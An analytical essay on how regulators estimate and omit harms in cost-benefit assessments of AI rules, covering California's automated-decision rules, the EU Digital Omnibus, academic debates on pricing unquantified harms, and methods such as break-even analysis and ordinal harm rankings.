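The benefit that California estimated in dollars is far less certain than its size suggests. Behnke and colleagues started with losses that Californians had reported to the FBI from seven crimes, including identity theft and ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They projected that these losses would be $2.4 billion in 2027. They multiplied that figure by five because they assumed that victims report only 20% of losses. They then assumed that the new rules would prevent 12.6% of the total, or $1.5 billion.

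The 20% comes from an FBI finding about the victims of one ransomware gang, Hive. The 12.6% comes from a worldwide IBM survey, in which a data breach cost badly non-compliant companies $5.05 million on average, $560,000 more than the average for all companies.

Behnke and colleagues took this 12.6% difference as the share of losses that the rules would prevent. But the badly non-compliant companies may also have had older computers or fewer security staff, so making them comply might not remove the whole difference.

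The growth forecast is a bigger problem. The researchers divided each crime's total growth between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years and used the result as a yearly growth rate. If losses rise from $100 million to $900 million over eight years, total growth is 800%, so this method gives 100% a year. The correct yearly rate is about 32%. At 100% a year, losses would reach $25.6 billion.

The forecast benefits grow by about half each year, from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $5.1 billion in 2030, so the researchers evidently compounded the inflated rates. They expected reported losses to reach $105.2 billion by 2036. Including unreported losses, the total would be $526 billion, or more than $13,000 per Californian in a single year.

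If losses instead stayed at the 2027 level, the benefits would total about $15 billion over ten years. The costs would be about $11 billion if the 2030 figure of $800 million continued, so the benefits would still exceed them by about $4 billion. If victims reported 40% of losses instead of 20%, the benefits would fall to about $7.6 billion, below the costs, and whether the rules were worthwhile would depend on the harms that were not valued in money.

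### From the draft to the final rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules before adopting them. According to its final statement of reasons, "automated decisionmaking technology" now means technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a program that only advises a manager can fall outside the rules. During the consultation, the privacy group EPIC (2025) had objected that the proposed definition already left out many harmful uses, and asked the agency to cover systems that only assist a decision.

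Other changes affect which harms companies have to look for and write down:

- Profiling people in public places now triggers a risk assessment only in sensitive locations, such as clinics and places of worship.
- The rules on training AI no longer refer to deepfakes or generative models.
- Testing whether software discriminates became an example of a safeguard, no longer a required part of the assessment.
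- Companies must still identify the harm to people's privacy but no longer have to document it in the risk assessment report.

Under the last change, a company can comply with a report that describes its safeguards but not the harms they are meant to address. The regulator said it made most of these changes to simplify implementation "for businesses at this time". It also cited public comments.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August and September 2025, puts the final rules' cost at $4.8 billion over ten years and their benefit at $282 billion. The draft rules' estimated benefit averaged almost $19 billion a year, or nearly $190 billion over ten years. The counted benefit rose by about half even though the final rules offered less protection against automated decisions. That protection was given no money value, so weakening it could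 not reduce the total.

The statement compares the final rules with a looser alternative costing $7.8 billion and a stricter one costing $19.6 billion. The looser alternative costs more than the final rules, which makes little sense. Both figures are close to what the 2024 draft implies, so the regulator seems to have updated its estimate for the rules but not for the alternatives. The stricter version's benefit, $186 billion, also matches the benefit of the draft rules. In 2024 the regulator lacked the information to estimate the added benefit of stricter rules, and the $186 billion includes nothing for it, so the stricter version could not come out ahead however much harm it prevented.

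The regulator acknowledged the main difficulty. It called the unquantified benefits "much more significant" than the costs. The rules began to apply on January 1, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank.

### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. According to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's summary, the package would link the start of the high-risk AI rules to the availability of technical standards and other support. The rules would apply up to 16 months later than planned.

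The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) says the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, while upholding Europe's highest standards of fundamental rights and safety. That figure covers data and cybersecurity laws as well as AI, according to the Commission's *Digital Package* page, and the 2021 assessment suggests that AI accounts for a small part of it. Compliance and checking would cost suppliers €800 million over 16 months at €600 million a year, the top of the earlier range. A delay postpones some of that cost without removing it.

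Slides from the European Commission refer readers to a staff working document for the analysis supporting its proposals. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, says in *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* that the proposals lack a comprehensive impact assessment, and that this is a particular problem where they could weaken safeguards for fundamental rights. It calls the savings estimates "one-sided" and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. It also has concerns about the policy itself, fearing that looser rules would strengthen large foreign technology companies.

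When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it could say what the law would cost but not how much harm it would prevent. It therefore had no earlier figure for the protection people would lose in the meantime when it proposed a delay in 2025, though it could say what businesses would save. Leaving a rule's benefits unmeasured weakens the case for adopting it and, later, the case against postponing it.

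The loss may be smaller than 16 months of full protection. The Commission argues that late standards make the law difficult to implement, and a company that doesn't know how to test for bias may protect few people by trying. This is a good argument for some delay, but without an estimate of how well companies would have complied, it doesn't show how long the delay should be.

Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for a European Parliament committee, separates administrative simplification from changes to safeguards. Letting companies file one report instead of three can save money without exposing anyone to more harm, so an estimate of the savings alone is nearly complete. When a safeguard is weakened or delayed, such an estimate leaves out the harm the safeguard might have prevented.

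The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its negotiating position on the AI part on March 13, 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on March 18, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Jacques Delors Centre later wrote that negotiations on the AI part were in their final stage.

### What each assessment left out

The table sets the three analyses side by side. For the Omnibus, the first and last rows follow the Jacques Delors Centre's criticism.

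| | AI Act (2021) | California (2024–2025) | Digital Omnibus (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs in money | €200 million to €600 million, including checks | $4.8 billion over ten years | None set against the savings |
| Benefits in money | None in the table of benefits | $282 billion from less cybercrime | Up to €5 billion saved by businesses |
| In words only | Safety, rights, trust, jobs, environment, lost innovation | Discrimination, privacy, control over data, distress, innovation | Upholding rights and safety, room for innovation |
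| Absent | Number of people protected, oversight in the total cost | Value of AI services that people lose or get later | Comprehensive assessment of impacts |

### The lost benefits of AI

Rules can also do harm by delaying a useful product or keeping it off the market. The people affected are hard to find. An applicant rejected by a biased program may suspect the bias, but a patient has no way of knowing that a program nobody sold would have caught their cancer. An assessment that counts only compliance costs leaves this harm out.

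Suppose a safety check causes a six-month delay to a hospital program that would prevent 40 deaths a year. The delay leads to 20 deaths. If the check has a one-in-five chance of catching a fault that would have killed 200 people, it saves 40 lives on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is one in 20, it saves only 10 and does more harm than good. Officials can learn almost nothing about which case they are in from the developer's bill for the check, which might be €7,000.

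The Commission discussed lost innovation in 2021. It wrote that compliance would make AI projects more expensive while greater trust would increase demand for them, but it did not estimate the net effect. It accepted that investors might move away from high-risk uses and that some products might no longer be profitable in Europe. Its example was recruitment software that is profitable only if the supplier doesn't have to prevent it from discriminating against women. In that case, the Commission wrote, equal treatment takes priority over the lost business under the law.

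That case is easy because few people would miss the product. A harder one is a cheap, useful tool that treats everyone fairly but can't cover the fixed costs of compliance. Those costs, at €6,000 to €7,000, are about 4% of the cost of a €170,000 system but 20% to 23% of a €30,000 one. Small companies make many of these cheaper tools, and the Commission conceded that its support for such companies would not fully offset the costs. It thought the rules were very unlikely to keep the technology out of Europe because the market is so large. That may be true of large suppliers, but it is weak evidence that a specialised program for a few dozen clinics would still be sold.

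The Commission also cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that companies adopting AI quickly would gain about 122% in economic value by 2030, while slow adopters could lose around 23% of their cash flow. It used these figures to argue for faster adoption, not to estimate how much value the law would add by increasing trust or remove by raising costs. The forecast would be a poor basis for either estimate, because companies that adopt AI quickly may already be better managed.

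For California, Behnke and colleagues went one step further and put the draft rules' costs into a model of the state economy. It predicted $31 billion less investment in 2027, $50 billion less output and 98,000 fewer jobs. It also predicted that growth would overtake these losses in later years, but savings from reduced cybercrime drove that recovery, so it depends on the same doubtful forecast. The model includes lost business activity but not what consumers lose when a helpful service never appears.

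The researchers wrote only a short paragraph on innovation, in which they expect companies to respond to the restrictions by investing in new ways to set their products apart. Some will, but redesigning a product to keep customers may leave a company less money for products it would otherwise have built. The researchers also present a reduction in targeted advertising as a benefit, on the grounds that such advertising tends to promote low-quality sellers, but they don't consider whether some people find the advertisements useful.

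Both governments therefore left harms unmeasured on each side of the comparison. These harms can't be assumed to cancel out, because they fall on different people and depend on different facts. Testing hiring software might prevent thousands of wrongful rejections without delaying anything important, while applying the same test to a program that detects strokes could lead to deaths by delaying its use. An average over all high-risk systems would hide both results.

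## Good and bad reasons for leaving a harm out

When the European Commission marked safety and rights as "Not quantifiable", it at least gave a reason for leaving them out of its figures. Assessors tend to give one of five reasons: the harm is too small to matter, it is the same under every option, someone has already counted it elsewhere, no defensible number exists for it, or nobody can compare it with the other harms. Any of these can be a good reason. An assessor can usually check whether a harm is small, equal or counted elsewhere, but economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about harms that lack a number or a common measure.

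### Too small to matter

Analysts have limited time, and a harm that couldn't change the ranking isn't worth months of work. This is a good reason to leave a harm out only if they have estimated, at least roughly, how large it could plausibly be and found it smaller than the gap between the options. The assessment of the French model Lucie called fine-particle pollution "marginal" without making such an estimate.

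The test has to cover all the omitted harms together. Suppose chatbot A scores 4 units lower on harm than chatbot B, and the analyst leaves out six harms that could each add 1 unit to A's total. No single one would reverse the result, but all six together would.

An average can also make a harm that falls on a few people look small. A program that scores video interviews might wrongly reject one more applicant in 1,000 than a rival program does. If 1% of applicants stammer and all the extra errors fall on them, the program wrongly rejects an extra one in ten of them. Kaminski points out that risk analysts have often used the average person as their benchmark, in practice usually an adult white man, so policies based on their work can overlook anyone who differs from him.

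### The same under every option

A comparison of which option is worse can leave out a harm that is the same size under every option, because including it wouldn't change the answer. But options that cause the same kind of harm can cause different amounts of it. A reviewer comparing two companion chatbots might leave out emotional dependence because both cause it. If each chatbot has a million users, and 2% of one's users become dependent compared with 6% of the other's, the reviewer has left out a difference of 40,000 people.

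Equal rates don't justify leaving a harm out either. If both chatbots make 2% of their users dependent, but one is free and attracts five times as many people, it makes five times as many people dependent.

### Counted elsewhere

An assessor may reasonably leave out a harm that another study covers, because counting it twice would exaggerate it. But the other study has to include the whole harm, and the decision-maker has to see both results.

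For example, a consumer group comparing hiring programs might leave out privacy because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data. If an employer's assessment covers only how securely it stores applications, nobody has counted the harm from a program that guesses which applicants are pregnant. The consumer group may have no way to discover this omission because, as Kaminski notes, companies don't have to publish these assessments.

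Prices can mislead in a similar way. An analyst who includes a data centre's electricity bill counts the cost of the fuel but not the damage from the smoke from burning it.

### No defensible number

An assessor may prefer to give no figure because readers may mistake an invented one for a measurement. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman describe a bad example in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002). For a rule on arsenic in drinking water, the EPA needed a money value for a non-fatal case of bladder cancer. Nobody had estimated one, so its analysts used the value for chronic bronchitis. Their only explanation was that others had done so before and that nothing better was available.

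Leaving out a numerical estimate of a harm is reasonable if the evidence can't narrow the range enough to be useful and the assessor gives the harm some weight in another way. But assessors sometimes give no estimate because they can't give an exact one, as the EPA did when it cited "false precision" to stop putting a dollar value on cleaner air.

A hospital that says it can't estimate how many cancers a new scan-reading program will miss could test the program on old scans from 400 patients who turned out to have cancer. If the program missed eight, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 4%, or 10 to 40 missed cancers a year for a hospital with 1,000 such patients annually. That range is wide, but it excludes zero, and leaving the harm out would in effect count it as zero.

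Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who observed that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it thought the risk impossible to quantify. Not knowing the probability of an attack was a poor reason for the commission to plan as if none would happen.

### Harms without a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because they can get a base rate from records of many similar houses. People who assess AI have no such records for catastrophes that have never happened or for slow changes in society.

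The risk of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because there are too few past events, and a few years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Small incidents are also a poor guide to large ones. In complex systems, according to a passage Kaminski quotes, "numerous tiny events coexist with a few very large ones". If people's heights followed this pattern, most people would be very short and a rare person might be a hundred feet tall, so measuring a few hundred people would reveal little about the tallest.

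The judge Richard Posner tried to put a dollar value on such a risk anyway. He considered a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared could set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. He estimated the accelerator's net benefit at $400 million before counting that risk. He then valued human extinction at $600 trillion, using only $50,000 per life, and assumed a probability of 1 in 10 million, a figure he called arbitrary. Including the extinction risk subtracted $500 million, which turned the net benefit into a loss of $100 million. The table shows how the result changes with other probabilities.

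| Assumed chance of extinction | Net benefit of the accelerator |
|---|---|
| Not counted | $400 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $350 million |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner's figure) | –$100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | –$4.6 billion |

Posner's figure is weak evidence against the accelerator because it is determined by a guess about probability. But leaving the risk out would also have been a guess, and readers would have been less likely to notice it.

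Slow changes present a different difficulty. Their causes are hard to identify, even with plenty of observations, because there is only one society to observe. If pupils' writing gets worse over ten years in which chatbots spread, the cause could be the chatbots, or it could be phones, new teaching methods or school closures during the pandemic. Nobody can rerun the decade without chatbots, and if nearly every pupil uses them, there are few non-users for comparison.

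In 2023 Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, said, "We shouldn't regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm." *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature* (Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert, 2024) opens with this remark. Waiting can work for harms that arrive one at a time, because the early cases show what needs fixing. But the first case of a catastrophe may be the loss that a rule should have prevented, and a slow change may be hard to reverse by the time anyone has proved its cause.

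Cocito and colleagues argue that assessors start too late. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they say that people feel something is wrong before they can define the problem. A regulator might receive complaints about odd hiring patterns long before anyone identifies a biased program. An assessor who looks only for established types of risk, harm and damage may disregard those complaints. Complaints are a good way to discover harms, but they can't show how common a harm is, because some people are much more likely to complain than others.

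### The case against prices

Heinzerling and Ackerman expanded their argument in a 2004 book, *Priceless*. They think cost-benefit analysis can't work for health and the environment, even with more careful figures than the one for bladder cancer, because it requires prices for things that nobody can buy or sell.

Heinzerling and Ackerman's main example is human life. In 2002 US agencies put the value of a statistical life at about $6.3 million, which economists defend as a price for small risks and not for life itself. Heinzerling and Ackerman answer that if a life has infinite or immeasurable value, so does a millionth of one. But that argument would also count against driving to the cinema, which means accepting a tiny chance of death for an evening's entertainment, and few people would say that is a grave mistake.

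The argument about voting and buying is more convincing. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness, but said they would ski there if someone built it. They wanted the wilderness preserved as citizens but had no way to buy that as consumers. An analyst who looked only at their spending on lift tickets would conclude that they wanted the resort. Similarly, a commuter could use face recognition to skip a queue at the station and still vote to keep it off the streets.

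Heinzerling and Ackerman also object, in line with Slovic's findings, that a single price for a death doesn't reflect whether people chose the risk. A day of skiing, a day of construction work and drinking 20 litres of water with arsenic at the old legal limit all carried roughly the same risk of death, a little under one in a million. Skiers choose their risk freely, builders often accept theirs because they need the wages, and people who drink tap water haven't agreed to the arsenic in it.

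### Values with no common measure

Philosophers have a more general version of this objection. Two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, this can mean that there is no cardinal scale to show how much better one thing is than another, or no ordinal scale to show even which is better. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

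The difference between harms that can't be added together and harms that can't be compared at all affects what an assessor may leave out. Nobody can say how many late parcels are as bad as one wrongful arrest, but almost everyone would say the arrest is worse than a late parcel. Without a cardinal scale, an assessor can't add these harms together but can still rank them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a deeper problem, in which two options, such as becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher, are incomparable because neither is at least as good as the other.

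Incommensurability is therefore a good reason not to add harms into a single total, but a bad reason to leave one out of the comparison. For example, a city might be choosing whether to buy a face recognition system that would find 200 missing people a year and lead police to stop 1,000 innocent people. An official who says liberty can't be weighed against safety, and then reports only the missing people found, has still weighed them and given the stops zero weight.

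The economist Kenkel of Cornell University shows how leaving a harm out of a comparison implies a price for it. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration estimated that banning menthol cigarettes would bring $18.9 billion a year in benefits by reducing secondhand smoke. Kenkel imagines that the ban also creates an illegal market, and that police commit 5,000 violations of civil liberties a year while suppressing it. If the officials still rank the ban above doing nothing, they have implicitly valued the average violation at less than $3.78 million ($18.9 billion divided by 5,000).

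Kenkel says economists have no special expertise in the value of civil liberties, and should report the money and the number of violations side by side for others to judge. This keeps the harm in the comparison without claiming that economics can decide how much it matters. Whoever makes the decision will still implicitly put a price on the violations, but the public will know who chose it.

### Sunstein's defence of numbers

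The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, defends quantifying the effects of a measure as a remedy for predictable mistakes. People overreact to vivid dangers, copy each other's fears, and focus on a measure's benefits while overlooking its drawbacks. A ban on the pesticide DDT protects birds and may protect human health, but in poor countries it can also remove an effective means of fighting malaria. An official who has to count the effects on both sides is less likely to overlook the effect on malaria.

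Sunstein defends putting a price on risk by appealing to people's own choices. Suppose everyone would pay $60, and no more, to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk from their drinking water. A rule that removes the risk but adds $100 to each water bill makes them worse off by their own judgement, because they would rather have spent the money on something else. Overriding that judgement also shows too little respect for their right to run their own lives. Sunstein adds that we don't need to settle whether money and health share a common measure, because people already trade one for the other when they decide how much to pay for safety.

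Sunstein himself says the argument depends on people understanding the risk and on those who benefit paying the whole cost. Both conditions often fail for AI. Job applicants may not know that a program has screened them, and the employer or supplier pays for a bias test, at least at first. Sunstein also accepts that people may have a right not to face very high risks, regardless of how much they would pay to avoid them. His example is poor people who face a 1-in-20 chance each year of dying from polluted water.

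Some supporters of cost-benefit analysis make a bolder claim about government waste. They cite a study that estimated that safety measures cost from nothing to $99 billion per year of life saved, and a related estimate that spending the same money better could save 60,000 more lives a year. The $99 billion measure was a limit on chloroform from 48 pulp mills. Heinzerling and Ackerman reply that the government had never proposed it, or any of the other ten pollution controls they list from the study. The costs of measures nobody adopted are weak evidence of how much governments waste, though this doesn't refute Sunstein's point about mistakes.

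### What happens to a harm without a number

The best reply to Heinzerling and Ackerman is that if officials choose by the total, a harm that an assessor declines to put a number on counts as zero.

Government analyses very often omit benefits or leave them unquantified. Sinden found important benefits missing from most of the EPA analyses she studied. She also cites Masur and Eric Posner's examination of 106 analyses from US agencies, of which only two fully quantified both costs and benefits and 36 quantified no benefits at all. Similarly, only 28% of the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments put a money value on any benefits.

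Describing an uncounted harm in words may not make up for leaving it out of the numbers. *Does counting change what counts?* (2024) reports 21 experiments in which about 23,000 people made choices, such as which of two employees to prefer, with some qualities given as numbers and others not. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision-making*, the numbers consistently crowded out star ratings, bar charts and verbal descriptions. The effect could be smaller among officials, who, unlike the participants, have months to study a rule, and a harm described in words may still carry some weight.

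Sunstein's supporters can use this evidence that people overlook harms described only in words to argue for putting numbers on more harms, while his critics can use it to argue against deciding by totals. Sinden prefers the second approach. In LPE Project's *The Shaky Legal and Policy Foundations of Cost-Benefit Orthodoxy in Environmental Law*, she warns that the best choice in a simplified model may not even be a good one in reality. She favours rules that don't need a total, such as requiring companies to cut pollution as far as is feasible. These rules avoid pricing the harm, but someone still has to decide how much expense is feasible, and a great deal of harm can remain if a company finds a cut too expensive.

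### Why risk regulation suits countable harms

Kaminski argues that this bias affects risk regulation as a whole, because such regulation works best on problems that officials can quantify. They can set a limit for a toxic chemical and test whether a factory meets it. They can't do the same for the fairness of an AI system, because people disagree about what counts as fair. Some lawyers think a bank avoids discrimination if it ignores race and treats everyone by the same rule, while others think it must also consider whether the rule keeps a disadvantaged group down.

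The draft AI Act required companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds". An engineer who chooses the metric is making a political decision that looks technical. Kaminski gives an older example from food safety. Regulators who had tested chemicals on animals worked out what was safe for people using a factor of 100, which they had chosen largely by intuition.

One objection is that Kaminski's criticism fits only one type of risk regulation, the heavily quantitative type that US agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. But under a 1970 environmental law, agencies publish a statement of a project's likely effects for public debate, and they can describe many of those effects in words. Human rights impact assessments also deal with harms that are hard to count. The Commission itself let safety and rights influence its choice for the AI Act without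 putting a monetary value on either.

Kaminski anticipates much of this objection, describing four types of risk regulation and accepting that some are qualitative. Kaminski also ends by asking lawmakers to deal with the weaknesses of risk regulation, not to abandon it. The objection still narrows the conclusion, because regulators can consider a loss of dignity if the law lets them describe it and act on the description. Kaminski's account explains well why dignity is left out when regulators must compare a total with a threshold.

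### Reasons that assessors seldom give

Assessors may leave out a harm simply because the organisation they are assessing holds the only good data on it, as AI companies do for the energy their models use. *Reckoning With Conservatives’ Bad Faith Cost-Benefit Analysis*, from the Center for American Progress, an openly partisan think tank, describes a US Department of Transportation rule that required the department's agencies to use the best data known to the department but gave them no way to obtain data from companies. It warns that a company could withhold its data and then sue an agency for failing to consider them.

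One argument for letting companies keep their assessments private is that staff may look harder for faults if competitors and critics won't read what they find. That could well be true, but outsiders can't tell from a private assessment whether the company found no harm or never looked. Kaminski is sceptical that companies will reduce risks for the public's benefit without outside checks.

A legal mandate can also limit what assessors study. Under the GDPR, they look at how the use of personal data might affect people's rights and freedoms, so they have no reason to add up a data centre's emissions. Leaving emissions out is sensible if someone else is responsible for counting them, but otherwise the harm goes uncounted even when every assessor follows the law.

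Limited money and time explain many other omissions. Heinzerling and Ackerman blame the bladder cancer figure on these limits, not on laziness or bad faith. Pricing an illness takes a new study each time, so analysts reuse old estimates. The same limits affect lists of AI risks. The MIT team left out documents in languages other than English because it couldn't afford to translate them.

Finally, the assessor may have a stake in the result. Kaminski worries that the GDPR leaves companies to define harms to "fairness" and "fundamental rights" in ways that suit them. Such a stake is a reason to check an assessment more carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone left out a harm on purpose.

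### Evidence of a motive

A case from the US Department of Labor offers better evidence. In December 2017 the department proposed to repeal a rule that stopped employers from taking their workers' tips. Its published analysis said it had not quantified the effects. Two months later the press reported that its staff had estimated that billions of dollars could pass from workers to employers. Senior officials reportedly told the staff to change the method, and left the estimate out even after the figure had come down. The Center for American Progress recounts the case from those press reports. If the reports are accurate, the officials removed the estimate because of what it showed. Congress outlawed employers' taking of tips in 2018, and the department never completed the repeal.

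The evidence is weaker in a second case the think tank describes. In 2015 the EPA valued the benefits of a rule protecting wetlands at $306 million to $501 million. In 2017, when the agency wanted to repeal the rule, it said the data were too old and uncertain to use in its main analysis. Sinden notes that excluding the data cut the estimated benefits by 85% to 90%, to less than the costs. The timing is suspicious, but the agency gave a technical reason that may have been sincere. A reader could test whether it was by checking if the agency kept equally old figures for the costs.

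Accusations against AI companies should meet the same standard of proof. A critic accused Google of hiding information because its water figure for a Gemini prompt left out the water used by power stations. Evidence that managers had seen an internal estimate of that water and removed it would support the accusation far better than the omission alone.

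## How to keep unmeasured harms in a comparison

Readers can rarely prove why an assessor left a harm out, but they can insist that the report make every omission easy to see. An assessor can do this without putting a price on every harm.

### A procedure for assessors and reviewers

Suppose a state is deciding whether to require yearly bias audits of the software employers use to screen job applicants. The assessor first lists every effect anyone has raised, with its status and the reason for it. All the figures in this example are invented.

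| Effect of requiring audits | Status | Yearly amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' fees and staff time | In the total | $40 million cost | Market prices exist |
| Fewer lawsuits against employers | In the total | $10 million benefit | Court records show typical costs |
| Fewer wrongful rejections | In its own unit | Up to 100,000 applicants | No accepted price |
| Useful software that reaches employers late | In words | Unknown | No data on delays |
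| Electricity for running the tests | Excluded | Under $20,000 | Too small to change the result |

An excluded effect stays on the list, next to the rough estimate that justified excluding it, so a reviewer can challenge one entry without redoing the study.

The assessor also has to draw the same boundary around every option. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that measuring a single training run or a single reply isn't enough to compare AI models. For each request, they add the emissions from running the model, a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and the emissions from training and experiments divided by the total number of requests the model will ever serve. The next table applies this method to two invented models, leaving out hardware and experiments for simplicity.

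| Carbon dioxide | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model, per reply | 1.0 g | 1.5 g |
| Training, in total | 1,000 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Both, per reply, if the model gives 1 billion replies | 2.0 g | 1.6 g |
| Both, per reply, if the model gives 10 billion replies | 1.1 g | 1.51 g |

Model A looks cleaner if the assessor counts only the replies. With training included, Model B is cleaner up to 1.8 billion replies, and Model A beyond that. An assessor who can't predict how much people will use the models can report that threshold instead of naming one model as cleaner.

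If a harm has no accepted price, the assessor should report the physical quantity closest to what people suffer. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) describes a federal efficiency rule for clothes dryers and air conditioners that would cut mercury emissions by 0.073 tons. The Department of Energy published only that figure, so readers couldn't tell whether it meant one sick child or a thousand.

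Each uncertain quantity needs a low and a high estimate, so that the assessor can recalculate the result with the values that most favour each option in turn. If the ranking changes, the evidence isn't enough to rank the options. Fernandez and colleagues describe similar checks in the last stage of a life-cycle assessment, when analysts examine whether their data are complete and consistent and how sensitive the result is to those data.

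Unmeasured harms belong beside the headline result. "Audits cost $30 million more than they save" is accurate but misleading on its own, because the figure includes nothing for protecting applicants from wrongful rejection. The assessor could add a sentence saying so, but people tend to overlook words when they have numbers, so it helps to give that protection a number too.

### Break-even analysis

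Break-even analysis can keep unmeasured harms in the comparison. The audits cost $40 million and bring $10 million in counted benefits, so the uncounted protection must be worth at least $30 million for the audits to break even. That is $15 for each of the 2 million applicants.

But most applicants would probably have received the same decision without an audit. If the audit affects only 5% of them, the same $30 million has to come from 100,000 people, or $300 each.

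| Applicants whom the audits protect | Value needed per person |
|---|---|
| All 2 million | $15 |
| 100,000 (5%) | $300 |
| 50,000 (5% affected, but audits catch only half the faults) | $600 |
| 2,000 (0.1%) | $15,000 |

The audits look easy to justify in the first row and hard to justify in the last, although the required total is the same in both. An assessor should therefore divide this total by the number of people the rule would actually help, and explain where that number comes from.

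A qualified applicant who stays unemployed for an extra week could easily lose more than $300. But the employer usually hires someone else, who gains the wages the first applicant lost, so the loss to society is smaller than the lost pay. That loss consists mainly of the unfairness and of jobs going to less suitable people. It grows if many employers use the same program, because one fault can then shut a person out of a whole occupation.

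Masur and Posner discuss an example from Cass Sunstein in which a clean-water rule costs $200 million. If the rule improves 20 small lakes that few people visit, each improvement must be worth $10 million to justify the cost, which seems unlikely. If it improves 200,000 busy lakes, $1,000 each is enough. They reply that people around the 20 lakes might benefit enormously and people around the 200,000 hardly at all. They call the calculation "idle" because an agency still needs some estimate of the benefit before it can decide.

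That criticism is too strong when the threshold is very high or very low, because a rough judgement is then enough, but it is fair for thresholds in between, which probably include $300. Break-even analysis can't determine what the protection is worth or whether the audits provide any.

It also works poorly when several amounts are unknown. If the audits delay useful software, each $1 million of benefits lost to the delay raises the $300 threshold by $10. The state would then need to judge two uncertain amounts together.

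An option can pass the test without being the best one. Suppose stricter audits cost $70 million, bring the same $10 million in counted benefits and protect 150,000 people. Compared with no audits, they break even at $400 per person. Compared with the ordinary audits, they cost $30 million more and protect 50,000 more people, or $600 for each additional person. If protection is worth $450 per person, both kinds are better than no audits, but the ordinary audits are the better choice.

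Some people will also object that freedom from discrimination is a right and that no amount of money justifies giving it up. They can use the calculation to see what the audits cost, but it can't resolve their objection.

### Publishing a guess

Masur and Posner want agencies to go further and publish their best guess at every uncertain benefit. In their example, a factory starts using a chemical that causes cancer in rats at very high doses. Some workers complain of headaches, but nobody has studied the chemical's effects on people. Protective masks would cost $1 million. An economist who accepts only established effects would put the masks' benefit at zero.

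An experienced safety official suspects that the chemical is dangerous. When asked for numbers, she guesses that 100 workers will be exposed, that each will have a 1% chance of fatal cancer, and that half will get ten headaches a year. At $6 million per death and $20 per headache, the masks are worth $6.01 million.

Almost all of that comes from the official's guess of a 1% cancer risk. The masks would break even at a risk of about 0.17%, so she could have overestimated the risk by a factor of almost six without changing the answer. If she publishes the guess with its break-even point, readers can see how much depends on her judgement.

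Under the proposal, agencies would also have to plan how to test their guesses, then revisit them after, for example, one or five years. If the revised figures no longer justified a rule, the agency would have to change or repeal it. The White House office that reviews regulations would compare agencies' guesses and trust an agency less if it often had to correct its guesses.

Masur and Posner give the example of a 2011 rule that gave more disabled workers a right to adjustments at work, such as voice-recognition software. Each adjustment costs employers $150 on average. The agency could have guessed that each adjustment was worth $1,000 to a worker, which would justify the rule. If employers later produced good surveys showing a value of only $50 or $100, the agency would have to admit that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits.

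Masur and Posner respond to the objection that such guesses are arbitrary by arguing that zero is more arbitrary. People will sometimes use drones to spy on their neighbours, for example, even though nobody knows how often. Masur and Posner accept that officials may choose guesses that support the rule they already want, but think a published number is easier to challenge than a vague reference to unquantified benefits.

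They are probably right, but only if somebody collects the evidence. A biased agency could neglect to test its guess, and the people who lack protection may not be able to afford their own survey. Employers could challenge a guess of $300 per applicant much more easily than rejected applicants could defend it.

Agencies could often collect data instead of guessing. In 77 of the 106 major rules that Masur and Posner examined, agencies blamed missing data or similar difficulties for not quantifying an effect. They called an effect unquantifiable in principle in only nine. In one case, the Department of Homeland Security said it couldn't value a change to visa rules because it didn't know how long applicants waited abroad under its own procedure.

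### Ranking harms without measuring them

An ordinal ranking can include harms that have no common measure, because it uses only their order. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) tested such a ranking on reports from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. Experts had made 816 annotations, each recording a type of harm and a group it affected.

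Vei and colleagues ranked nine groups by severity, from artists (1) through workers (5) and vulnerable groups (7) to the general public (9). They drew a curve for each type of harm and used the area under it as the score. This score equals the average rank of the affected groups, minus 0.5, divided by nine. If half the annotations for a harm concern workers and half concern the general public, the average rank is 7 and the score is 0.72.

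They also calculated the lowest and highest scores that any other order of the groups could produce.

| Type of harm | Score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

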